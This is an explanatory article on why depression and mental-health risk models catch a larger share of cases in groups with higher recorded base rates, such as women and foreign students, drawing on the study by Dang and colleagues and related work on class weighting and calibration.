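# Sex, ethnic and nationality differences in the sensitivity of mental-health risk prediction models

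## What do these models predict, and what does a true-positive rate measure?

Machine-learning models that predict the risk of depression and other mental-health problems often have higher sensitivity for one group than another, meaning they catch a larger share of that group's true cases. This is often the group with the higher recorded rate of illness. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) found that their models caught a clearly larger share of depressed women than of depressed men in three of four datasets, and a larger share of depressed foreign students than of depressed French students at a university in Nice. In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025) found higher sensitivity for boys among Welsh children in contact with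 social services, where boys also had the higher recorded rate of mental-health problems.

Sensitivity, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of people with a condition whom a model flags.

### Inputs, labels and scores

A mental-health risk model is a formula that turns facts about a person, most of them ordinary, into a number. For adults in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), Dang and colleagues used 86 items, such as age, income, medical history and prescriptions. They left out participants' own accounts of their feelings, their sleep, diet and exercise habits, and drugs specific to depression, because these nearly reveal the outcome being predicted. For UK Biobank, a British research cohort of mostly middle-aged and older adults, they had up to 143 items, including early-life circumstances and traumatic events. The Welsh inputs included school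 exclusions, hospital diagnoses and whether a child was in care.

The model learns from people whose outcome researchers already know. This recorded outcome is called the label. In NHANES, the label came from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3 each, and a total of 10 or more counted as depression. In UK Biobank, the label was a depressive episode found in hospital records or reported by the participant. A Welsh child counted as a case if a doctor had diagnosed them, or if child mental-health services had treated them or had them on a waiting list. A "case" in this literature is therefore a person with a positive label, which is not always the same as a person who is ill. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label.

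Dang and colleagues tried two types of model. Logistic regression, the simpler one, gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training means choosing weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. Gradient boosting adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Both types produce a score, which leads to a decision only once somebody sets a threshold. The model then flags anyone whose score is at or above that threshold.

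### Detection and prediction

Researchers often use "prediction" for two tasks. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur later.

The NHANES model is diagnostic, meaning it estimates who would score 10 or more on the questionnaire now. The UK Biobank model is prognostic. Dang and colleagues started with 461,033 people who did not have depression when they joined, of whom 18,112 (3.9 per cent) later had a recorded episode. A prognostic model may flag someone who is well at the time, and some of what will determine the outcome has not happened yet. The order of events also matters, so for children who became cases, Crowley and colleagues counted a risk factor only if it came before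 the first record of a mental-health problem.

### Where the data come from

All these datasets are population cohorts, which are large groups drawn from the general population, or a defined part of it, whose data researchers collect or obtain. The cohorts are formed in different ways, which affects who is in them.

Volunteer cohorts such as UK Biobank, which enrolled people at 22 centres between 2006 and 2010, contain people who agreed to take part. Representative surveys such as NHANES sample the national population at random, so they reflect its makeup more closely but are usually smaller (36,259 participants between 2005 and 2018, in this case). National registers hold a health system's routine records. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used 110,204 hospital admissions from one such register, the Norwegian Patient Registry, to model deaths from sepsis.

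Linked public records combine files from several services. The Secure Anonymised Information Linkage Databank in Wales matches health, education and social-care records through an anonymous identifier. Crowley and colleagues joined 18 of its datasets to follow 26,820 children, none of whom had to volunteer. But such records contain only the problems that a service noticed, and Crowley and colleagues acknowledge that children who never reached help count as healthy in their data.

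### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men for current depression and flags everyone who scores 0.5 or higher. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases | 200 | 100 |
| Cases the model flags | 150 | 50 |
| Cases the model misses | 50 | 50 |
| Non-cases the model flags | 120 | 120 |
| Non-cases the model does not flag | 680 | 780 |
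| **Base rate** | 20% | 10% |
| **True-positive rate** | 75% | 50% |
| **False-positive rate** | 15% | 13% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 56% | 29% |
| **Accuracy** | 83% | 83% |

The true-positive rate is the share of cases that the model flags, here 150 of 200 women and 50 of 100 men. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 120 of 800 women and 120 of 900 men. Many studies instead give specificity, which is 100 per cent minus the false-positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are cases, here 150 of 270 women and 50 of 170 men.

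Sensitivity is easy to confuse with positive predictive value. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is calculated among people who have the condition, while positive predictive value is calculated among people the model flags, and the flag is all a doctor has at the time. Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If the model had the same true- and false-positive rates for men as for women, it would flag 75 male cases and 135 male non-cases, so only 36 per cent of flagged men would be cases.

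Accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, is the same for both sexes, with 50 missed cases and 120 false alarms in each group. But the model misses 50 of 200 depressed women and 50 of 100 depressed men, so a depressed man is twice as likely to be missed. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because most people in both groups are not depressed. A model that flagged no men at all would classify about 90 per cent of them correctly, more than the model in the table does. For this reason Dang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 80 per cent for women and 68 per cent for men.

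In real data, too, a model can be more accurate for one group but have a lower true-positive rate for it. *Social determinants of healthy aging*, which predicted healthy ageing rather than mental health in the US research cohort All of Us, reports an accuracy of 0.77 for Black participants and 0.70 for White participants, but true-positive rates of 0.34 and 0.81 respectively. The study found no evidence of bias towards either group, based on the ratios of accuracy and of positive predictive value.

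All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold as well as the model. Lowering the threshold for men until the model catches 70 of the 100 cases might raise the number of non-cases it flags from 120 to 252. The model would then find 20 more depressed men but raise 132 more false alarms, and its positive predictive value would fall from 29 to 22 per cent.

### AUC and calibration

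The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises a model's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. The best of the Welsh models reached 0.75. Comparing AUCs also gives a rough idea of how much harder prediction is than detection. In *Predictive performance of self-perceived health for depressive symptom development*, a study of older Europeans, self-rated health had an AUC of 0.730 in men and 0.707 in women for present depressive symptoms, and 0.699 and 0.677 for symptoms two years later.

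Men had a slightly higher AUC both times, though the study did not formally test the difference. Sensitivity can still be higher for women, as found elsewhere, because AUC depends only on the order of scores within each group. If most men score below a shared threshold, the model can miss most male cases even if it ranks them above other men.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often cases occur, so that about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent turn out to be cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would ruin calibration without changing AUC. A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in each group. The 2,000 people in the table include 300 cases, or 15 per cent. A model with an average predicted risk of 15 per cent for both women and men would match that total but understate the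 women's risk and overstate the men's.

### Class weighting

When cases are rare, few people have a risk above 0.5, so a model with that threshold flags hardly anyone. A common response is class weighting, which counts errors on the rarer outcome more heavily in training. The usual formula sets each outcome's weight to 0.5 divided by its share of the data. In the Welsh data, where about a fifth of the children had a mental-health problem, those children got a weight of 2.53 and the others 0.62, a ratio of about four to one.

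In the invented table, cases are 15 per cent of the people, so the ratio of the weights is 85 to 15, and weighting multiplies each person's odds by roughly that ratio. Someone with a true risk of 15 per cent has odds of 15 to 85. After weighting, the odds are even and the score is 0.5. The threshold of 0.5 therefore falls at average risk, and the model flags far more people than it would without weights.

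In the Welsh study, the weighted logistic regression had similar sensitivity and specificity. But Crowley and colleagues did not apply the weights to the gradient boosting model, which had low sensitivity in every group. The models also differ in other ways, so the weights may not explain all of the difference in results.

Weighting makes calibration worse. Andersen and colleagues tested a closely related method, resampling, which duplicates or synthesises cases or discards non-cases until the two are equal in number. Across ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, resampling did not usefully improve AUC and generally made calibration worse. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular resampling method, concludes that moving the threshold shifts sensitivity just as much without changing the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies in that review reported a calibration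 measure.

### Protected attributes and equal opportunity

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality, across which researchers compare a model's performance. They can only compare attributes that the data record. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that US studies mostly collect race, while many European countries record ethnicity and nationality. They treat race, ethnicity and gender as social categories and sex as a biological one, and add that a variable for sex will often also reflect effects of gender.

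Equal opportunity is the criterion that true-positive rates be the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, wrote it for two groups as

Pr(flag | group 0, case) = Pr(flag | group 1, case).

Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires equal false-positive rates. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the lowest and highest group true-positive rates. Dang and colleagues subtract the highest from the lowest, so the difference in the invented table is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 that they accept as fair.

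Hardt and colleagues were thinking of loans and college admissions, where the positive outcome is a good one, such as repaying the debt. In screening, the positive outcome is an illness, and being flagged is the benefit because it can lead to care. Whether equal sensitivity is the right aim is disputed.

### Missed cases and false alarms

If screening misses a person with depression, help depends on somebody noticing the illness in another way, which is far from certain. General practitioners correctly diagnose depression in 47.3 per cent of cases, according to *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis*. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), estimates that only half of patients with major depression are identified, and warns that the untreated illness can disrupt daily life and raise the risk of heart disease and death.

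A false alarm should lead to an assessment that finds no depression. This takes time and money, and it can cause worry. The USPSTF also lists unnecessary treatment, labelling and stigma, though for suicide-risk screening, where evidence of harm is limited. Even a good test can produce many false alarms. The PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity are both 85 per cent, so among the 1,000 men in the table it would detect 85 of the 100 cases and raise 135 false alarms.

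The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression. The UK National Screening Committee, or UK NSC (2026), did not recommend screening at its last review, in 2020, partly because the test would wrongly identify many people. It opened a new consultation in May 2026.

Dang and colleagues, whose models are meant for primary care, judged a miss to be worse than a false alarm because a clinician who sees a wrongly flagged patient can still correct the error. The choice of threshold quantifies that judgement. According to Van Calster and colleagues, acting on a predicted risk of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found. This holds only if the score is a calibrated probability. In the weighted example above, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 15 per cent, so acting on it means accepting nearly six false alarms per case rather than one.

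## What did the study of four populations find?

Dang and colleagues trained separate depression models on data from American teenagers at risk of maltreatment, students in Nice, a sample of the US population (NHANES) and British volunteers (UK Biobank). In three of the four populations, sensitivity (the share of depressed people the model caught) was higher for women than for men. The gap was 11.2 percentage points in UK Biobank, 16.7 in NHANES and 41.0 among the American teenagers. Among the students in Nice, women and men had nearly the same base rate of depression, and the gap was not statistically significant. But the Nice model caught a larger share of depressed foreign students than of depressed French students, and the foreign students had the higher base rate. Few of the ethnic differences were statistically significant.

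### The four datasets

The datasets differ in size, in the age of the participants and in what counts as a case.

| | LONGSCAN | FUUS | NHANES | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | France | United States | United Kingdom |
| People | 911 | 4,184 | 36,259 | 461,033 |
| Age | 18 at outcome | Mostly 18 or 19 | Under 20 to over 80 | Mostly 40 to 80 |
| Label | Self-reported depression at 18 | Depressive symptoms at a medical visit | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | Later depressive episode, from hospital records or self-report |
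| Cases | 363 (doubtful, see below) | 528 | 3,168 | 18,112 |
| Task | Prediction | Detection | Detection | Prediction, within ten years |

LONGSCAN, the Longitudinal Studies of Child Abuse and Neglect, followed children from the age of 4 at five sites. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* (Choi and Cohen, 2025) describes how each site recruited children, who were not typical of American children overall. One site took low-income children from primary-care clinics, and another recruited from a programme for high-priority infants. Two sites enrolled children who had been reported to child protection services, and the last enrolled children in the custody of those services.

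Dang and colleagues kept the 911 of LONGSCAN's 1,354 children who completed an interview at 18 that included a depression outcome. The inputs were up to 23 variables on demographics, lifestyle and adverse experiences, some measured repeatedly between early childhood and the teenage years. The label came from a questionnaire with a specific question about having depression. Choi and Cohen, who studied 839 members of the same cohort, instead used a 50-item symptom inventory at 18 and counted anyone above the clinical cut-off on at least one of its scales, which cover anxiety and anger as well as depression.

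Tran, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Health assessment of French university students and risk factors*, collected the student data, which Dang and colleagues call FUUS, at compulsory medical visits to the University of Nice's health service in 2012 and 2013. Nearly nine in ten of the students were in their first year. Dang and colleagues describe a two-step label, in which students who reported at least two of four symptoms were then fully assessed against the criteria for major depression in the DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. But Tran and colleagues define a positive screen as two of the four symptoms over the past year, and they count 528 such students, exactly the number of cases in Dang and colleagues' study. The label therefore seems to mark a positive screen, which is a much looser standard than a diagnosis of major depression.

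Because of these differences, base rates can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets. For example, the UK Biobank rate measures later episodes, while the NHANES rate measures current symptoms.

### Models and testing

The results below are for logistic regression. Dang and colleagues describe those for gradient boosting as qualitatively similar.

They tested the models by k-fold cross-validation. In this method, the researcher splits the data into k parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the part left out, then repeats this until every part has been used for testing. This way, no model is tested on people it was trained on. The article gives k as 5 for UK Biobank and 10 for the other datasets. The 2022 preprint by Dang and colleagues reverses these numbers but reports identical performance figures, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The tests were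 internal, meaning that no model was tested on people from a different dataset.

Dang and colleagues used Tukey's range test, which compares every pair of groups while limiting the chance that any pair looks different by luck.

According to the preprint, every model also used class weighting. With the usual formula, an error on a UK Biobank case would count about 24 times as much as an error on a non-case. The UK Biobank model's balanced accuracy was 0.729, but without weights it would be close to 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5.

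| Measure (95% confidence interval) | UK Biobank | NHANES | FUUS | LONGSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.729 (0.725–0.734) | 0.719 (0.711–0.727) | 0.615 (0.598–0.632) | 0.621 (0.577–0.664) |
| AUC | 0.800 (0.794–0.806) | 0.793 (0.785–0.800) | 0.671 (0.647–0.695) | 0.644 (0.590–0.699) |

Dang and colleagues conclude that models predict better with more training data. The two large datasets did produce much better models, but they also had more inputs and different labels, so size may not be the only reason. FUUS has more than four times as many people as LONGSCAN, but its model's balanced accuracy was no better. One likely difficulty with the student data is that the strongest risk factors were rare. Tran and colleagues found that students who had trouble memorising lessons had about eight times the odds of depression, but only 81 of the 4,184 students reported this trouble.

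Even the best of these models would raise many false alarms. If the UK Biobank model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.729, it would flag about 133,000 of the 461,033 participants. About 13,000 of those flagged would go on to have a recorded episode of depression, so there would be about nine false alarms for every case found.

### Women and men

The table lists the base rates from the preprint next to the gaps in sensitivity. Dang and colleagues plot each group's sensitivity but give only some of the gaps as numbers.

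| Dataset | Base rate, women | Base rate, men | Women's rate divided by men's | Women's sensitivity minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUUS | 12.9% | 12.2% | 1.06 | Not significant |
| UK Biobank | 4.5% | 3.2% | 1.41 | 0.112 |
| NHANES | 10.9% | 6.5% | 1.68 | 0.167 |
| LONGSCAN | 36.0% | 19.4% | 1.86 | 0.410 |

All three significant gaps have p-values below 0.001 and exceed the 0.1 difference in either direction that Dang and colleagues accept as fair, though the UK Biobank gap only just exceeds it. The base rates imply that about 6,900 men in UK Biobank went on to have depression. If the model had caught the same share of male cases as female cases, it would have identified about 770 more of these men. The same calculation gives about 190 more men in NHANES and 32 in LONGSCAN, which had only about 78 male cases.

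Dang and colleagues report that false-positive rates followed a similar pattern to true-positive rates, so the group in which the models caught a larger share of cases generally also had more false alarms. The models flagged women more readily whether or not they were depressed, so higher sensitivity for women does not mean that the models are better at telling depressed women from other women.

The sex gap grows with the ratio of the base rates and is not significant where the ratio is close to one. FUUS is a rough control because its model was about as weak as the one for LONGSCAN, but sex was almost unrelated to the label. When Tran and colleagues adjusted for other risk factors, women's odds of depression were 0.94 times men's (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.16). A weak model alone is therefore not enough to produce a large sex gap.

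The student data would also allow a more direct test of whether base rates cause the gap. Tran and colleagues found anxiety in 9.8 per cent of the women and 4.6 per cent of the men. If base rates are the cause, a model trained on the same students to detect anxiety should have clearly higher sensitivity for women. Dang and colleagues modelled only depression, so they did not run this test.

### Ethnicity and nationality

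| Dataset | Group | Share of participants | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN | White | 24.7% | 35.1% |
| | Black | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| | Other or multiracial | 19.4% | 32.8% |
| NHANES | White | 41.9% | 8.6% |
| | Mexican | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| | Other Hispanic | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| | Black | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| | Other or multiracial | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| UK Biobank | White | 93.9% | 3.9% |
| | Black | 1.7% | 3.2% |
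| | Asian | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| | Other or multiracial | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| FUUS | French | 92.4% | 12.3% |
| | Foreign | 7.6% | 16.2% |

In LONGSCAN, the model was least sensitive for Black youths, who also had the lowest base rate. The confidence intervals for Black and White youths did not overlap, and Dang and colleagues single out only this ethnic difference as significant. In NHANES, sensitivity was lowest for the "other or multiracial" group, which again had the lowest base rate, but the differences were not significant.

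In UK Biobank, sensitivity was lowest for people who answered "do not know" or preferred not to state their ethnicity. They make up about 0.5 per cent of participants, and the preprint does not list their base rate.

Differences in base rate may not fully explain the gap between Black and White youths. Choi and Cohen cite earlier research in which the link between maltreatment and mental illness varied by race and ethnicity. If maltreatment is a weaker sign of depression in one group, a model that relies on it will rank that group's members less accurately, even if base rates are equal. Separate AUCs for each ethnic group would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Dang and colleagues do not report them in the article itself.

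Karim Lekadir, the study's senior author, has summarised the results as showing that standard models predict depression more often in women, people with lower incomes and White populations. The results for sex and income support this, but only LONGSCAN clearly supports the claim about ethnicity. In NHANES, White participants had a slightly lower base rate than Black participants, and the study found no significant difference in sensitivity between them.

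The nationality result comes only from the students in Nice. Sensitivity was higher for foreign students than for French students, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Sex cannot explain this difference, since Tran and colleagues found that 92.3 per cent of the men and 92.4 per cent of the women were French. But only 320 students were foreign, and about 52 of them were cases. "Foreign" also covers every nationality other than French, so the result may not hold for any particular one.

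Dang and colleagues examined one attribute at a time, so they don't report the sensitivity for Black young men in LONGSCAN, who belong to the lower-sensitivity group on both sex and ethnicity. They say future work should examine combinations of attributes.

### How Dang and colleagues explain the gaps

Their main explanation is the difference in base rates. A model trained on data in which more women than men are depressed learns to associate depression with being female and with other characteristics more common among women. It then gives men lower scores, so a single threshold identifies a smaller share of depressed men than of depressed women.

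As evidence, they compared the scores that their UK Biobank model gave to men and women. Men received lower scores than women, both among people with depression and among those without (p < 0.001 for both), which fits the explanation. The p-values indicate little about the size of these differences, because even a small difference would be statistically significant in a dataset this large.

For the other attributes in the study, sensitivity was also mostly higher in groups with higher base rates. In NHANES, 13.3 per cent of people with low incomes were cases, against 6.1 per cent of those with high incomes, and sensitivity was 0.249 higher for the low-income group. This comparison is especially informative because it uses the same data as the sex comparison. Base rates and sensitivity both differed more by income than by sex. In UK Biobank, people with diabetes or cardiovascular disease had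 higher base rates of depression, and sensitivity was higher for them too. In both datasets, sensitivity was lowest for the education group with the lowest base rate.

Sensitivity followed the base rate less closely across age groups. In NHANES, people over 80 had the lowest base rate, at 5.7 per cent, but sensitivity was lowest for people under 20, whose base rate was 7.1 per cent. Dang and colleagues suggest that the under-20 group may be too small to reflect the true rate of depression at that age, but the over-80 group was even smaller. Many of the confidence intervals for age overlapped, so the order of the groups may be due to chance.

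Base rates also do not determine the size of a gap. The sex gap in LONGSCAN is much larger than the income gap in NHANES, even though the base rates differ by a smaller ratio between the sexes than between the income groups. Dang and colleagues point to the role of sex in the models, since it was the most important input for both types of model in LONGSCAN but ranked much lower in NHANES and UK Biobank. They argue that data on more people and more risk factors reduce the bias because the model then depends less on sex.

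This is plausible, because sex will account for more of the score if a model has few other inputs. But the comparison cannot show whether the number of people or the number of risk factors matters more, because the datasets differ in both, as well as in age and label. Adding inputs may not help if they are related to sex. When Dang and colleagues removed the protected attribute from the training data, the gaps only partly closed, which suggests that other inputs carried some of the same information.

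Besides base rates, Dang and colleagues list a lack of representation and differences in the distribution of risk factors as possible causes of the differences in sensitivity, alone or in combination. Their data give little support to the idea that the models work worse for groups with few members. Women and men were present in similar numbers in all four datasets. Sensitivity was lowest for Black youths in LONGSCAN, although they were the majority, and it was higher for foreign students than for other students in Nice, although foreign students were a small minority. In each of these cases, the group with the higher base rate had the higher sensitivity.

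The most direct evidence for the explanation is that reweighing narrowed the gaps. Reweighing makes group and label statistically independent in the training data. It changes the suspected cause without changing the people or their characteristics, whereas the comparisons between groups show only correlations.

### Inconsistencies in the results

The number of LONGSCAN cases does not agree with the base rates for women and men. Both versions of the study report 363 cases and 548 non-cases, an overall base rate of 39.8 per cent. But the preprint's table gives base rates of 36.0 per cent for women and 19.4 per cent for men. An overall rate must lie between the two groups' rates, so 39.8 per cent is impossible if the table is right.

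Weighting the two rates by the number of women and men gives 28.7 per cent, or about 261 cases. The rates for the three ethnic groups give the same result. This suggests that the table comes from a consistent set of labels with about 261 cases. The figure of 363 does not look like a simple typing error, since 363 and 548 add to the correct total of 911. Dang and colleagues may have used two definitions of depression at different stages. The same check on the other three datasets gives totals that match the stated numbers of cases.

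The discrepancy makes the exact base rates in LONGSCAN uncertain, and therefore also the ratio of 1.86 for this dataset, which has by far the largest gap. The direction of the result does not change, since Dang and colleagues also state in the text that depression was more common among women.

The other inconsistency concerns false positives. In explaining their correction method, Dang and colleagues write that a shared threshold of 0.5 gives men a lower true-positive rate and a higher false-positive rate. The second claim appears in both versions but conflicts with the rest of the study. If the model gives men without depression lower scores than women without depression, fewer of those men should reach the threshold. The study also reports that false-positive rates followed a similar pattern to true-positive rates, which implies that men had fewer false positives.

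The correction is another sign that "higher" is probably a mistake for "lower". It lowers the threshold for men, to 0.43 in the preprint's example, and Dang and colleagues say that men's false-positive rate then reaches an acceptable level. But lowering a threshold can never reduce the number of false positives, so if men already had the higher rate, the correction would leave it the same or make it worse.

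A model that missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women, and also raised more false alarms among healthy men than among healthy women, would be worse at telling depressed men from healthy ones, and a new threshold could not fix both problems. If the model detects a smaller share of depressed men but also raises fewer false alarms among healthy men, it may rank men as well as it ranks women and flag fewer of them.

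## How can different base rates produce different sensitivity?

Different base rates can produce a gap in sensitivity even if a model estimates everyone's risk correctly and ranks both groups equally well. The size of the gap depends on the base rates, the threshold and how well the other inputs separate cases from non-cases.

### From base rate to score

The argument is easier to follow in odds than in percentages. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular person is a case:

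odds for the person = odds in the person's group × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how common the person's other characteristics are among the group's cases and among its non-cases. If they are twice as common among cases, the person's odds double. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds for the person = log-odds of the group's base rate + evidence

The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is positive if the person's characteristics point towards depression and negative if they point away from it. The scores of any model calibrated within each group follow this equation.

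In UK Biobank, the base rate of depression was 4.5 per cent for women and 3.2 per cent for men. If the threshold is the overall rate of 3.93 per cent, women start above it and men start below it. The model then flags a woman unless her other characteristics multiply her odds by less than 0.87, but flags a man only if his multiply his odds by at least 1.24. Depressed people whose multiplier, or likelihood ratio, lies between 0.87 and 1.24 are flagged if they are women and missed if they are men. If likelihood ratios are distributed the same way among depressed women and depressed men, the gap in sensitivity equals the share of cases in that range.

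Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, give an example in which every score equals the person's true risk. Two groups of equal size have base rates of one third and two thirds. The model is perfectly calibrated and has the same AUC in both groups, but cases in the group with the lower base rate get lower scores than cases in the other group. Forcing cases to have the same score distribution in both groups, and likewise non-cases, would make the risk estimates wrong.

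### Why a threshold of 0.5 can mean average risk

Dang and colleagues combined a threshold of 0.5 with class weighting, which places the threshold at about average risk. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive exactly how weighting changes a score. If an error on a case has weight β, an error on a non-case has weight 1 − β, and a person's true risk is p, the score that minimises the weighted error is

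score = βp / [βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)].

Balanced weighting sets β to 1 minus the overall base rate, so someone whose true risk equals that rate scores 0.5. A weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the same people as an unweighted, calibrated model whose threshold is the overall base rate.

In UK Biobank, β would be about 0.96. A woman whose risk equals the women's base rate would score 0.54, and a man whose risk equals the men's base rate would score 0.45, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. The weights multiply everybody's odds by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio of women's odds to men's.

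The formula applies to neural networks as well as logistic regression. Caplin and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, with β set to 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. The scores were calibrated only when β was 0.5, which weights both kinds of error equally. Applying the formula in reverse calibrated the other scores.

Experiments with real and simulated patients show how much sensitivity depends on the threshold. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20 per cent of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. They tried lowering the threshold to 0.192, the rate of malignancy in the training data, and also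 tried keeping it at 0.5 but balancing the training data by resampling. With these changes, sensitivity rose to between 69 and 75 per cent and specificity fell to between 74 and 78 per cent, while the AUC hardly changed.

In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models*, Lazic (2025) tested weighting on 100 simulated observations, 13 per cent of them cases. Weighting raised sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.15 to 0.69 and left the AUC at 0.83. Lazic prefers weighting to changing the threshold because thresholds chosen after a model is built are often unstable.

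### A formula for sensitivity

Calculating the gap requires an assumption about how the evidence varies from person to person. A convenient one is that the evidence follows one normal distribution among cases and another among non-cases, both with the same standard deviation, d.

Calibration then determines the two averages. Evidence that multiplies the odds by some factor must be more common among cases than among non-cases by the same factor, so evidence that doubles the odds must be twice as common among cases. With equal standard deviations, this is possible only if the average is d²/2 for cases and −d²/2 for non-cases. The averages are then d² apart, which is d standard deviations, so a larger d means better separation.

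The AUC gives the value of d. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, a randomly chosen case has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen non-case with probability Φ(d/√2). Therefore

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC).

The model flags a person if the log-odds of the group's base rate plus the evidence reach the log-odds of the threshold. Writing logit(p) for the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], the two rates are

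true-positive rate = Φ(d/2 + [logit(group base rate) − logit(threshold)]/d)

false-positive rate = Φ(−d/2 + [logit(group base rate) − logit(threshold)]/d).

The threshold here is a true risk, so for a weighted model it is the overall base rate, not 0.5. If a group's base rate equals the threshold, the term in square brackets is zero, and sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(d/2). A lower base rate makes that term negative and reduces both sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

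The cancer data are a check on the normal assumption. The AUCs were between 0.79 and 0.80. For an AUC of 0.795, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.27 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.72 at a threshold equal to the base rate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues observed sensitivities of 0.31 and about 0.7 at these thresholds.

### Gaps in the four populations

The calculations in this table are illustrative and do not come from Dang and colleagues. They use the AUCs and base rates that Dang and colleagues report, with the overall base rate as the threshold.

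| Dataset and groups | AUC | Base rates | Overall base rate | Calculated sensitivities | Calculated gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, women and men | 0.800 | 4.5%, 3.2% | 3.93% | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.112 |
| NHANES, women and men | 0.793 | 10.9%, 6.5% | 8.74% | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.167 |
| NHANES, low and high income | 0.793 | 13.3%, 6.1% | 8.74% | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.249 |
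| FUUS, women and men | 0.671 | 12.9%, 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.04 | Not significant |
| FUUS, foreign and French | 0.671 | 16.2%, 12.3% | 12.6% | 0.78, 0.60 | 0.18 | Significant, size not stated |
| LONGSCAN, women and men | 0.644 | 36.0%, 19.4% | 28.7% | 0.82, 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.410 |

For UK Biobank, the AUC of 0.80 gives d = 1.19. In log-odds, the base rate is 0.14 above the threshold for women and 0.21 below it for men. Dividing these differences by d and adding d/2 gives 0.71 for women and 0.42 for men. Applying Φ to these values gives predicted sensitivities of 0.76 and 0.66.

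The calculated gaps for UK Biobank and NHANES are within about 0.01 of the reported ones. Base rates of this size, one shared threshold and an ordinary AUC can therefore produce gaps as large as those Dang and colleagues found, even if the model is no worse at recognising depression in men. The formula also gives men in UK Biobank a lower false-positive rate than women (0.22 against 0.32), consistent with the finding that false-positive rates mostly followed the same pattern as true-positive rates.

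Other factors could still have contributed despite the match. Each AUC describes a whole dataset, but the formula requires the AUC within each sex, which could differ between women and men. Errors could also cancel out, for instance if the model ranked men slightly less accurately but also underestimated the difference in base rates. The formula also uses the recorded base rates, which may not reflect the true rates of depression.

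Using the overall AUC in place of the AUC within each sex matters most in LONGSCAN. The overall AUC partly reflects how well sex alone separates cases from non-cases. With LONGSCAN's base rates, a model that used only sex would have an AUC of 0.60, not far below the full model's 0.644. The AUC within each sex is therefore probably lower than 0.644, which would make the calculated gap even larger. With an AUC of 0.59, for example, the gap would be 0.81.

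The formula thus overestimates the LONGSCAN gap, perhaps by a lot. One possible reason is that the model was not calibrated within each sex, which is a risk with only 911 people. Fitting methods for small datasets often shrink the weight of every input, including sex, and this would narrow the gap. The LONGSCAN case count is also uncertain. If the true overall rate were 39.8 per cent, as the stated 363 cases imply, the calculated gap would be 0.43, close to the reported one. But that overall rate contradicts the group rates used in the same calculation, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

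A difference in base rates does not guarantee a sensitivity gap of the size the formula gives. In NHANES, the base rate was 11.8 per cent in the "other Hispanic" group and 6.2 per cent in the "other or multiracial" group, for which the formula gives a gap of 0.21. With roughly 400 and 240 cases, a gap of that size should have been easy to detect, yet Dang and colleagues found no significant ethnic differences in NHANES. Either the model was not calibrated within these groups or the evidence was not equally strong in both.

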